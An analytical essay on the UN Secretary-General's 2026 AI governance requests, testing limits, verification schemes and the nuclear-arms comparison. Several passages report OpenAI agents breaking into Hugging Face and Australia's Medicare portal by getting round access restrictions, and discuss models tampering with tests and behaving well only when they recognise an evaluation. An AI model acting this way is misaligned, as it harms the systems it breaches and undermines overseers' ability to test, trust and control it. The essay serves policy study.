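Oversight is the most important of the three where the harm could be very large. Accountability in the narrow sense works mainly after the event, by making somebody pay or explain, and it prevents harm only if the prospect of paying makes people careful. A company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company worth $500 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a system that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. Then

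expected damage to the world = 1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion

expected loss to the company = 1% × $500 billion = $5 billion

Even if the courts work perfectly, the release is worth the risk for the company but far too risky for the world. An existential catastrophe might leave no courts. Oversight is therefore needed to give someone the power to stop the release beforehand.

Guterres was less clear about who should be accountable to whom. He blamed a concentration of power in companies, but the requests Reuters quotes are addressed to countries. At the Security Council on 24 November, he clarified that accountability "must also reach the companies that build these systems", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned against letting AI become "a convenient alibi", as it would if a commander or an executive blamed the machine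 for their own choice.

A company can answer to its home government, but its systems may harm people in other countries. Those people did not elect that government, which may care more about the company's success than about their complaints. To hold the company accountable, they need either a right to act against it directly or a promise from its home government to act on their behalf. Guterres asked for global coordination "because this affects us all", but did not say which of these he wanted.

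In November Guterres offered a standard for judging success. He said that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account, and that "the same standard must apply" to AI. In aviation, a regulator must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, investigators from outside the company examine crashes, and the regulator can ground every aircraft of the same type. Under this standard, an AI developer would need outside approval before releasing an advanced system and would have to report its accidents, and an authority could withdraw the system from use. Guterres did not spell out these duties, and some of the governments in the hall would have rejected them.

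### Sharing information about risks

Guterres said that the countries leading in AI "must share information on emerging safety risks". He named no countries, but the request makes little sense unless it includes the United States and China.

Companies hold most of the information, so a government would first have to require domestic developers to report incidents to it. It would need to define an incident, set a deadline and decide who should receive the report. The definition would have to be narrow enough that officials aren't overwhelmed by reports of trivial errors, but broad enough that companies can't argue their accidents don't qualify.

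There is also a good reason for secrecy. A detailed account of how an agent broke into a hospital's computers would help other hospitals defend themselves, but criminals could use it too. Security researchers deal with this by telling the owner of a flawed program about the flaw and publishing once the owner has repaired it. That works less well for AI models, because the developer may not know how to repair the flaw.

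A narrower version of what Guterres asked for was already under discussion. Two days before the speech, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed that the US and China notify each other of AI safety incidents, and that Presidents Trump and Xi would consider the proposal at their summit that week. Reuters reports that the system would cover incidents with implications for national security. It would leave out most harm to ordinary users, and no other countries would take part.

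### Testing together

He also asked the leading countries to "cooperate on testing and evaluation", which could involve a little cooperation or a lot. Two governments might only exchange testing methods, which would require them to give up almost nothing. They might agree to run the same tests on their own companies' models and compare the results. Or they might let each other's experts examine the models, which would be far more informative but would expose commercial and military secrets.

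By November, Guterres was asking for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". Verification is harder than evaluation between rivals. American officials can evaluate an American model, but their Chinese counterparts will want to know that the results are genuine and that the model tested is the one in use.

Even honest testing has limits, which a short calculation makes clear. Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each task, and that it passes n independent tests without a failure. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, satisfies

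(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

A thousand perfect results rule out only failure rates above about 0.3 per cent. If copies of the system carried out a million tasks a day, they could still fail up to 3,000 times daily. Pooling two countries' tests would lower that limit only in proportion to the total number of tests. Testers would need about three million perfect results to show that failures are rarer than one in a million.

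The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the system behaves the same way in both. The Scientific Panel had raised the problem that a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. In that case, more tests of the same kind will make the testers more confident without making anyone safer. Joint testing could still help, because a second team with different methods is more likely to catch what the first team missed.

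### Common safeguards

Third, Guterres asked these countries to "work towards common safeguards that protect us all". The argument for common safeguards is the one he made on 16 September about a race to the bottom. If every developer must take the same precautions, none loses customers by taking them.

Guterres did not say what the safeguards were. They might include keeping agents off the open internet during tests, recording everything they do, and restricting access to models that can help someone make a weapon. In November he called for "common baselines" for frontier systems, meaning minimum requirements for the most advanced AI. Somebody would have to decide which systems count as frontier and keep revising that decision as cheaper models matched their capabilities.

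Rivals may agree only on a low baseline, and companies that now do more than the minimum might use the agreement as an excuse to do less. This risk is probably tolerable, because much of the danger depends on the least careful developer, and even a low baseline would improve its conduct.

### Responsible pacing

Guterres asked leaders to "advance the conditions for the responsible pacing of AI", along with the additional safeguards needed to address risks. Moyo reports that Guterres presented this as the next phase of the UN's work. The reports of the speech don't include a definition of "responsible pacing", but the phrase most naturally means matching the speed of AI development to the safeguards available.

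Guterres asked for the creation of conditions in which pacing AI development would be possible, but he did not ask anyone to pace it or slow down. This is consistent with his warning that isolated and unverifiable pauses would fail. It also allowed a government that opposed any slowdown to say that it agreed with him.

In practice, pacing would need a rule that no system may exceed a set level of capability until specified safeguards work. Guterres had come close to describing such a rule on 16 September, when, according to Xinhua, he spoke of identifying when increasingly powerful systems "may require stronger safeguards". Under such a rule, AI development could continue quickly if researchers developed the safeguards quickly.

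The panel's figures on software tasks give some idea of how hard it would be to keep safety work in step with AI development. If engineers took a year to design and check a safeguard for the best system of the day, new systems could complete tasks three to eight times as long by the time they finished. The safeguard might still work, but the engineers could not assume so. Either safety work would have to become much faster or developers would have to wait for it.

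Guterres did not specify what should wait. A rule might apply to training a new model, to using it inside the company, or only to selling it. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal tests, which a rule about public release would not have covered.

He did not say who would make the decision either. Companies already set their own thresholds, but they can change them when a competitor gets ahead. A company's home government would be more independent but has its own reasons to want to win. An international body could be fairer to everyone else, but it would need a way to monitor developers. Inspectors could count the chips in large data centres, since training the most advanced models takes enormous computing power. That method becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

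### A framework and its overseers

Guterres's most ambitious request was for a multilateral framework to manage the risks of AI, with "credible and independent oversight". A risk management framework is a procedure for identifying what could go wrong, estimating how likely and serious it is, deciding how much risk to accept, and checking that the precautions work. It can be voluntary advice or binding law.

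Mahmud writes that Guterres called for "binding international cooperation" on AI. The requests that the other reports quote do not include the word "binding", and "work towards" suggests something looser. Guterres used nearly the same wording again in November.

The oversight would be new, because none of the initiatives Guterres cited (the Global Digital Compact, the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel) gives anyone the right to enter a laboratory. An overseer would need trained staff, money, a legal right to see models and records, and permission to publish its findings. The General Assembly could vote to create such a body, but it cannot compel a company to give that body access. Governments would have to pass national laws or sign a treaty to do that.

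"Independent" is also ambiguous. A US government inspector would be independent of OpenAI, but officials in Beijing would hardly consider them neutral. An international team would be more credible to both sides, but each side would worry that the team's members might steal secrets for the other.

The framework would also have to set a limit on acceptable risk, which is the decision that divides people most. Someone who expects AI to cure many diseases may accept a higher risk than someone who expects to lose a job to it. A global catastrophe would also harm billions of people who have no vote in the countries that develop AI. Guterres said AI must be "shaped by humanity, with humanity and for all humanity", and he wanted developing countries to share in its benefits. Those are arguments for giving those people a say in the level of risk, but he did not propose a way to do so.

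Guterres set no date in the quoted requests. He was due to leave office on 31 December, and three Security Council straw polls on eight candidates had produced no clear successor, so nobody knew who would take over the work or how much they would care about it.

### Children and killer robots

Guterres said everyone should be able to agree on two subjects. He said children "must never become the test subjects for unregulated systems", which recalls the child safety pledge he had proposed in Geneva in July. He also asked leaders to resolve that "life-and-death decisions must never be surrendered to machines", and said killer robots must have no place in the future.

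Taken literally, the principle about life and death is too broad. It would cover a car that brakes automatically for a pedestrian, which must act in a fraction of a second without waiting for the driver's approval, and Guterres surely did not want to ban that. It would also cover the guns on some warships that can shoot down incoming missiles without a separate human order for each shot. In November Guterres referred more precisely to human control over "the use of force and the decision to kill" in battle, and said that the decision to use nuclear weapons must rest with human beings alone.

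The principle can also be too narrow. An officer who approves a target every few seconds because a computer recommended it is formally making the decision. To have real control, the officer would need enough time and information to disagree, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for causing delays. A rule against surrendering decisions to machines needs to specify these conditions, or an army can comply with it by having someone routinely approve the computer's recommendations.

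This was the only AI request in the speech for which treaty negotiations were a realistic next step. On 16 November, Guterres sent a video message to delegates from more than 120 countries at a review conference in Geneva. According to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), he urged them to move towards negotiating a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Restrictions would leave some autonomous weapons legal under certain conditions, so the proposed treaty was more modest than the line in his speech. His message came six weeks before the deadline he had once set for finishing the negotiations.

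### What the requests would have changed in Australia

An incident in June 2026 suggests what the requests might achieve. The example is not Guterres's own, since none of these accounts of his speech mentions it. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

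Information sharing would have made the clearest difference. If OpenAI had been required to notify the victim within, for example, three days of discovering a breach, Australia could have closed the gap in its defences and checked whether anyone else had used it. Such a rule would only work once the company knew what its agent had done, so it would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely.

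But the request as Guterres worded it might not have helped Australia. He asked the leading countries to share information, and the Reuters report does not say with whom. If the United States had told only China, the Australian government would have learned nothing. The American proposal for notifications between Washington and Beijing has the same limitation. A useful rule would require the company to notify the country that suffered the breach.

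Common safeguards had the best chance of preventing the breach. An agent that can reach only approved websites cannot easily enter a government portal, unless it gets around the restriction, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case. Joint testing might have revealed that the agent tended to go beyond its task, but it might also have missed this, especially if the behaviour was rare. Even a thousand clean results would have given little reassurance about a widely used system.

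The rule about life-and-death decisions would have made no difference. Pacing would have mattered only if the rule covered this activity and required developers to prove they could contain an agent before letting it act freely online. Independent oversight would have helped afterwards, because Australia could have asked investigators with access to OpenAI's records to establish what happened instead of relying on the company's account.

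Accountability works well for harms like the breach, which was limited, did damage that people could repair, and left the government in place to demand an explanation. It is much less clear that the same methods would work against a system that people could not stop.

### When nobody knows how to keep control

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano gave a reason to think Guterres's claim was too optimistic. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Hinton said that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

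Christiano worries about how developers train AI. They reward a model for scoring well, hoping it will learn to be helpful, but a score measures helpfulness imperfectly. If a developer rewards a model whenever a program passes its tests, the model can earn the reward by repairing the program or by tampering with the tests. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earns the reward. A more capable model can find more ways to cheat, and people will find the cheating harder to notice.

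If this is right, even a careful and fully accountable company could lose control of its system, because the method for keeping control does not yet exist. Guterres compared AI with aviation, but regulation made airliners safer because engineers already knew how to build safe aircraft and needed a reason to spend the money. Regulation could not have produced a safe airliner in 1890, when nobody knew how to build one.

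Accountability might make matters worse in one respect. A company that must pass an official test has a strong incentive to train its model until it passes. Rewarding the model for passing may make it better at tests but no safer in use. Independent examiners can reduce this risk by keeping their tests secret and changing them often, which is an argument for the outside oversight that Guterres requested.

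Hinton's statement that nobody knows how to control superintelligence is stronger evidence than Christiano's three-year forecast. It matches what the Scientific Panel found about highly autonomous AI, and anyone with a reliable method could refute it by demonstrating that method. The forecast depends on how fast AI improves and how badly training goes wrong. Christiano's "high risk" could also mean 20 per cent or 70 per cent, which would both be alarming but would justify very different sacrifices.

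Guterres's requests offer a partial reply. Oversight includes the power to stop a system, so an overseer could refuse to let a developer proceed until it had shown that it could control what it was building. A developer with no method of control would then have to wait. On this reading, accountability means that nobody may build a system they cannot answer for. Guterres did not go that far, and if Hinton is right, such a rule would amount to a halt on the most advanced systems.

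Testing can show that a model cheats, even if it cannot prove that a model never will. Pacing gives researchers more time to find a method of control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they will need between two and twelve years, with every moment in that range equally likely. If dangerously capable AI arrives in three years, the chance that they will be ready is 10 per cent. If governments delay it to five years, the chance rises to 30 per cent, which still leaves failure more likely than success.

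Slowing AI would help less if it also slowed safety research, some of which requires studying advanced models. It would help more if developers used the time to move people and computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Of Guterres's requests, pacing bears most directly on Hinton's and Christiano's warning, but he asked governments only to advance the conditions for it.

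## The comparison with nuclear weapons

Guterres urged AI rivals to come together "to manage shared existential risks", as the Cold War rivals had done, ABC News reported. Moyo writes that Guterres compared the challenge to "the management of nuclear weapons during the Cold War", when rival powers set up mechanisms to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. Guterres said AI "demands the same clarity of purpose and sense of urgency".

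Guterres was comparing the diplomacy, not the destructive power. Someone can accept that rivals could cooperate on AI as they did on nuclear weapons and still think AI is much less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to stop their ships from colliding, even though collisions were not in themselves a threat to humanity. AI could also be as dangerous as nuclear weapons but impossible to control by treaty.

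Neither ABC News nor Moyo reports that Guterres called AI as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and the Reuters story on the speech does not mention the nuclear precedent. Some earlier coverage had gone further. Massoud's headline of June 2023 put the AI threat "on par with 'nuclear war'", a view Guterres had attributed to scientists. In an article about Guterres's Geneva speech of July 2026, Common Dreams wrote that, "As with thermonuclear weapons during the Cold War", experts were warning that a poorly governed race towards human-level AI could threaten humanity's existence. That sentence is the outlet's own, but a hurried reader could easily attribute it to Guterres. Guterres himself came closest to the comparison in Davos in January 2025, when he said that nuclear weapons were no longer the only existential threat.

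Nobody can yet say whether AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, because the worst fears about AI concern systems that nobody has built. By contrast, two atomic bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945, and physicists can calculate what a larger one would do to a city.

Guterres has also repeated a separate claim he made in 2024, that AI makes nuclear war more likely. In November 2026 he called the integration of AI into nuclear command systems "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua. That danger does not depend on whether the Cold War offers lessons for governing AI.

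### What the Cold War rivals agreed

The United States and the Soviet Union started with the least demanding measure, a hotline, which they agreed to set up in June 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to send, translate and deliver, while their forces were ready to fight. The hotline was at first a teleprinter link. It limited no weapons and required little trust, since a leader who doubted a message could ignore it.

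In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how to check for them. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect with aircraft, but seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet government would accept only a few visits a year. Public alarm about radioactive fallout pushed both sides to settle for banning the tests they could detect from outside. They went on testing underground, and the arms race continued.

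Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the five countries that had already tested them promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and all parties were to share in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The United States and the Soviet Union could agree on the treaty because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb. The Soviet Union was most concerned about West Germany. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s.

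The superpowers did not limit their own arsenals until 1972. One treaty restricted missile defences to two sites in each country, and a five-year interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so a freeze would no longer lock in a large American lead. Each side could also count the other's missile silos by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites. But satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and the agreement did not limit them. Both countries fitted missiles with several warheads each, and their arsenals grew.

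The United States and the Soviet Union did not accept regular inspections of their missile sites until the 1987 treaty that abolished their intermediate-range missiles. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, seven months before Guterres held up the Cold War as an example.

This history supports Guterres's main point, because bitter enemies did make agreements that reduced the danger to both. But it took them a quarter of a century to get from the hotline to inspectors at missile sites, and their limits covered only what they could count while they raced ahead in other areas.

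The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, from the same period, turned out much worse. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then built an enormous secret programme, which was easy to hide because a weapons laboratory can look like any other laboratory. An AI agreement without verification could fail in the same way.

In the Russian text of the speech, Guterres accepts that competition will remain part of international relations, and asks that it take place in conditions that preserve stability and allow essential cooperation. The American proposal that Washington and Beijing notify each other of serious AI incidents fits that description, and is the nearest thing to a hotline for AI. A small precedent dates from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans and not AI should control the decision to use nuclear weapons,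 though neither country can check whether the other is keeping to it.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the General Assembly in 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and research reactors to weapons.

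The method resembles an audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where. Each plant records everything that enters and leaves. Inspectors visit, count and weigh items, measure their radiation, and compare the results with the records. Between visits, cameras monitor the storage areas, and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a container.

For each part of a plant, the inspectors calculate the "material unaccounted for":

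unaccounted for = opening stock + received − shipped − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 180. It should have 520 kilograms left. If the inspectors find 512, then 8 kilograms are unaccounted for, which the agency treats as roughly enough for a first bomb. But if they can measure the stock only to within 1 per cent, measurement error could easily explain about 5 of those kilograms, which is one reason they also need the cameras and seals.

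An audit of declared material cannot find a secret plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The agency responded with a stronger type of agreement, the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It also lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal undeclared work through, for example, traces of enriched uranium on a wall.

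The agency cannot punish a country that cheats. Its board can report the case to the Security Council, where any permanent member may veto a penalty.

### Counting chips but not copies

Specialised chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. Developers need thousands of them to train an advanced model, and a few companies make nearly all of the best ones. The data centres that house the chips are hard to hide because they need a great deal of electricity and cooling.

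A rough calculation shows the scale. In 2023 an American executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of that time, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and in practice perhaps 40 per cent of that. So

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer would need about 29,000 chips to finish in 100 days. The chips and their cooling would draw around 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes.

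A finished model is harder to track. If it has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up one byte, the whole model fits on a pocket-sized drive. At a gigabyte per second, someone could copy it in 17 minutes, and the owner would still have the original. The inspectors' equation would not detect the copying because nothing would be missing. Guterres described this difficulty to the Security Council in 2023, saying that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can be moved around the world "leaving very little trace", as Ratopati's *UN chief warns of risks of artificial intelligence* reports.

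Even the chip count becomes a less reliable measure of what developers can build over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for three years, developers could match the model in the example with about 1,300 chips instead of 29,000. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink like that. An AI agreement would have to keep lowering its limits, and at some point they would apply to universities and ordinary businesses.

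Another difference is that governments owned the missiles of 1972 and could order their armed forces to stop building them, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that signs an AI agreement must make its companies obey it, perhaps despite their lobbying. This seems a smaller obstacle than the copying problem. Governments already control who may buy advanced chips. According to the Scientific Panel, the United States and China together have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so an agreement could start with those two countries and a few dozen companies.

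Unlike a warhead, AI has thousands of civilian uses worth protecting. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since the same machines enrich uranium for reactors and bombs, but they can measure the difference. In most power reactor fuel, 3 to 5 per cent of the uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Nobody has found a similar measure for AI. An inspector who examines a model that finds software flaws learns little about whether its user intends to repair or exploit them.

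Nuclear weapons and AI differ most in how they would cause harm. Apart from accidents, a nuclear weapon harms people when a leader decides to use it. Deterrence gives leaders a reason not to attack, because they expect retaliation. If people lost control of an AI system, nobody would have decided to attack, so the threat of retaliation would deter no one. This might happen while a company was only testing its product.

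Agreement could be easier to reach on AI than on nuclear weapons, because an uncontrollable AI system would threaten its makers first, while building a bomb doesn't normally endanger the country that builds it. A government that believed this would want to stop even if its rival did not. But that belief was not shared in September 2026, when the American president was calling the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax. In 1963, all the negotiators knew that nuclear weapons worked. The incidents of summer 2026 were too small to change minds as the Cuban missile crisis had.

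### Checking an AI agreement

Researchers have worked out several ways to verify limits on AI without seeing everything a company does. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes one of the more detailed schemes. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep a record of the data and the procedure. Inspectors would repeat a short stretch of the training from some of the snapshots to see whether they got the same result. If they did not, the developer had been using the chips for something other than the recorded training.

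Inspectors would not have to check every chip. If a developer secretly diverts a fraction f of its computing work, and the inspectors check k randomly chosen pieces of that work, then

chance of catching the developer = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If f is 1 per cent, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of detection. But the checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about, the weakness that Iraq had exploited. Shavit's scheme therefore also tracks chips from the factory onwards, so that no country can build up a large secret stock.

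*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, examined a wider range of methods and concluded that countries could eventually rely on six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. A country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six at once. However, engineers had yet to build or seriously test much of this technology.

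Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart were more hopeful about the near term in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They accepted that many of the best technical solutions did not exist yet, but argued that physical access could often replace them. For example, if a chip's activity cannot be verified remotely, an inspector could check it in the data centre. This is plausible, but it requires political agreement to admit inspectors, and the superpowers took decades to let each other's in.

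Scher and other researchers at the institute proposed strict controls in a draft treaty of November 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American reporting threshold, and require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which fit in a single cabinet. The researchers set the limits this low because they fear that better algorithms will make small clusters dangerous. Inspectors looking for clusters of that size would need access to a very large number of ordinary buildings.

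These methods all suit rules about how much computing power a developer uses. They work much less well for rules about what a model may do once it exists, and Guterres asked for both kinds of safeguards.

### A useful analogy or a misleading one

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely heavily on the nuclear precedent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a country close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres. This threat, they say, could deter a reckless race as the fear of retaliation deterred nuclear war. They also want governments to track advanced chips as carefully as the material for nuclear weapons.

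The proposal to track chips is stronger than the proposal for deterrence. Deterrence needs a clear line, such as a missile launch. Nobody knows at what point an AI project becomes a bid for domination, so a nervous government might attack too early and start a war, or not notice until too late.

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear model. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that treating it within a nuclear framework creates unrealistic expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to leaving AI in a few trusted hands also applies to a nuclear-style regime.

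The critics are right about models already in circulation, which no inspector could recall, but less convincing about the most advanced training runs, which still depend on large, visible data centres. Rules for hospitals or banks would not cover those runs. The nuclear comparison is therefore useful for this narrow part of the problem, and probably for a limited time.

The comparison also creates a political problem for Guterres. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five countries to have nuclear weapons and bars all others from having them. An AI treaty on the same pattern would confirm the lead of the United States and China. Guterres had spent years asking for poorer countries to have more access to AI, and many of them would see such a treaty as a way to keep them out.

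### An atomic energy agency for AI

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a body like the IAEA with the right to inspect the most powerful AI systems. Guterres was open to the idea when reporters asked him about it the following month. At the Security Council in July 2023, he welcomed calls for a UN body on AI inspired by such models as the IAEA, the UN's civil aviation agency or its climate panel. These bodies do very different work, and the climate panel assesses research without inspecting anything. Guterres also asked the Council that day for "a sense of urgency" and "a learner's mindset". In his September 2026 speech he again called for urgency, but paired it with clarity of purpose rather than a learner's mindset.

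*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the report of Guterres's own advisory body, did not recommend an AI agency for the time being, but said that countries might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious. The UN then created the Scientific Panel, which is much more like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change than the International Atomic Energy Agency.

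The risk management framework that Guterres requested in September 2026 moves back towards the IAEA model, because it would have independent oversight. But he did not ask for an inventory of chips, inspectors or a procedure for reporting violators to the Security Council. The framework looks more like the agency's safety standards for reactors, which countries mostly adopt by choice.

Guterres has also used civilian nuclear power as a model of accountability, in Geneva in July and at the Security Council in November. The example supports his request for oversight better than his point about accountability, because licensing and inspection did far more to make reactors safe than the threat of having to pay for accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, an American law of 1957, limits how much the nuclear industry must pay after an accident, and international conventions generally place liability on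 the operator of a power station rather than the company that built the reactor.

The IAEA has also never fully inspected the five recognised nuclear powers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require them to accept the inspections that other countries must, and the agency checks only some of their civilian facilities, with their consent. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, which have most of the chips and can each veto any penalty in the Security Council. For those two, a closer precedent is the 1987 missile treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to verify cuts in each other's missiles.

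## How governments answered, September to December 2026

Donald Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, People's Daily Online reported. He promised to encourage the technology and to watch it "through the Department of Justice", according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. He wanted people to call AI "superintelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake, and said "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", as Moyo reports.

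Trump's objection had some basis. Guterres had not proposed that the UN control AI, but a framework with independent oversight would give outsiders some power over American companies. Trump also believed that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and the leading country has the most to lose when everyone accepts the same limits. That reasoning works if AI is a prize, but the leader will probably also be the first to face any danger of a developer losing control of its own system, so it has more reason than anyone to be careful. The Justice Department offers little protection against that danger, since prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken a law.

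Emmanuel Macron of France was more sympathetic. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, along with "the capacity to audit these models". He also said a race to build frontier AI was under way and France intended to take part. Taking part would help France audit models, because a country without an AI industry will struggle to find people who can examine an advanced one. But Macron wanted each region to be able to check AI for itself, whereas Guterres wanted common oversight. A successful French developer would also add another competitor to the race.

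Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel. He said that failing to regulate them would be an unforgivable omission. Three of the industry's chief executives addressed the Security Council the next day, so the companies were not ignoring the UN altogether, though giving a speech there requires much less of them than accepting its rules would.

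Lee Jae Myung of South Korea said AI could bring prosperity but would deepen inequality "unless we are properly prepared for it", and he announced a global AI hub to work on problems such as climate change and food security. He had heard the security arguments when he chaired the Security Council's AI debate in September 2025, where speakers warned of cyberattacks and autonomous weapons, according to CADE Project's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

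People's Daily Online does not quote any of the four describing AI as a threat to human survival. Trump had dismissed the idea as a hoax a week earlier. Macron and Lula accepted that somebody must check the companies, but for reasons of power and dependence that resembled Guterres's "tests of power". Lee made the clearest change of subject, from the first of Guterres's three threats to the third.

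Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine was more alarmed. He told the Assembly there was already a real possibility that AI would begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, and that "we need peace before we reach that point", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). For a country fighting an invasion, that is an existential threat to the state.

President Xi Jinping of China skipped the Assembly, Reuters reported. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, set out the country's position on AI at the Security Council the following day.

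### The Security Council, 23 September

France, which held the Council's presidency that month, had called the meeting. It was the Council's first devoted specifically to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the research organisation Security Council Report, cited in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A European diplomat told Reuters beforehand that the key question was whether interacting algorithms could one day trigger a war.

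Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists four invited speakers: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face. Guterres is not on the list. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, took part and pointed to the Global Digital Compact and the Scientific Panel, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

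Bengio told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said that independent experts had validated the evidence of AI agents misbehaving. He also said the companies could slow down, rejecting their excuse that competition prevents it.

The Scientific Panel's co-chair called for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. In July he had explained that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work, but he was now making them to the Council, the most political body in the UN, presumably in his own name. A government that dislikes the panel's findings could use this against the panel, though it is hard to see how he could have briefed the Council usefully without saying what to do.

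Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." He told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). If Bengio was right that the companies have no convincing technical solutions, this principle would require them to stop work on their most advanced systems. Altman did not draw that conclusion, but he said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. In the week since he and Amodei had first called for developers to "pace the frontier", both their companies had released new models, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The companies may have kept their word and finished their safety tests before these releases, but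 outsiders had no way of checking.

Amodei believed that AI, "if managed poorly", could be a risk to humanity as a whole. His proposals began with narrow agreements that governments could most easily accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, notification of incidents that matter for global security, and ways for states to assess advanced models and verify one another's commitments. These proposals were close to Guterres's list from the day before, but more specific.

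Unlike the others, Delangue thought the biggest risk was the "asymmetry of powerful AI", meaning that a few companies and countries have it while everyone else does not. He also warned against letting science-fiction imagery drive decisions, though he had reason to take rogue agents seriously because his company, Hugging Face, had suffered the July break-in. He wanted companies to be required to share the full record of what their agents do, and he recommended more open-source AI.

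His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, Reuters reported in *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). This complicates the design of common safeguards, because a rule that stops a model from helping criminals attack a network may also stop it from helping the victim, who urgently needs much of the same knowledge. But criminals can use an unrestricted model too, so the incident is a better argument for giving trusted defenders special access than for removing the restrictions.

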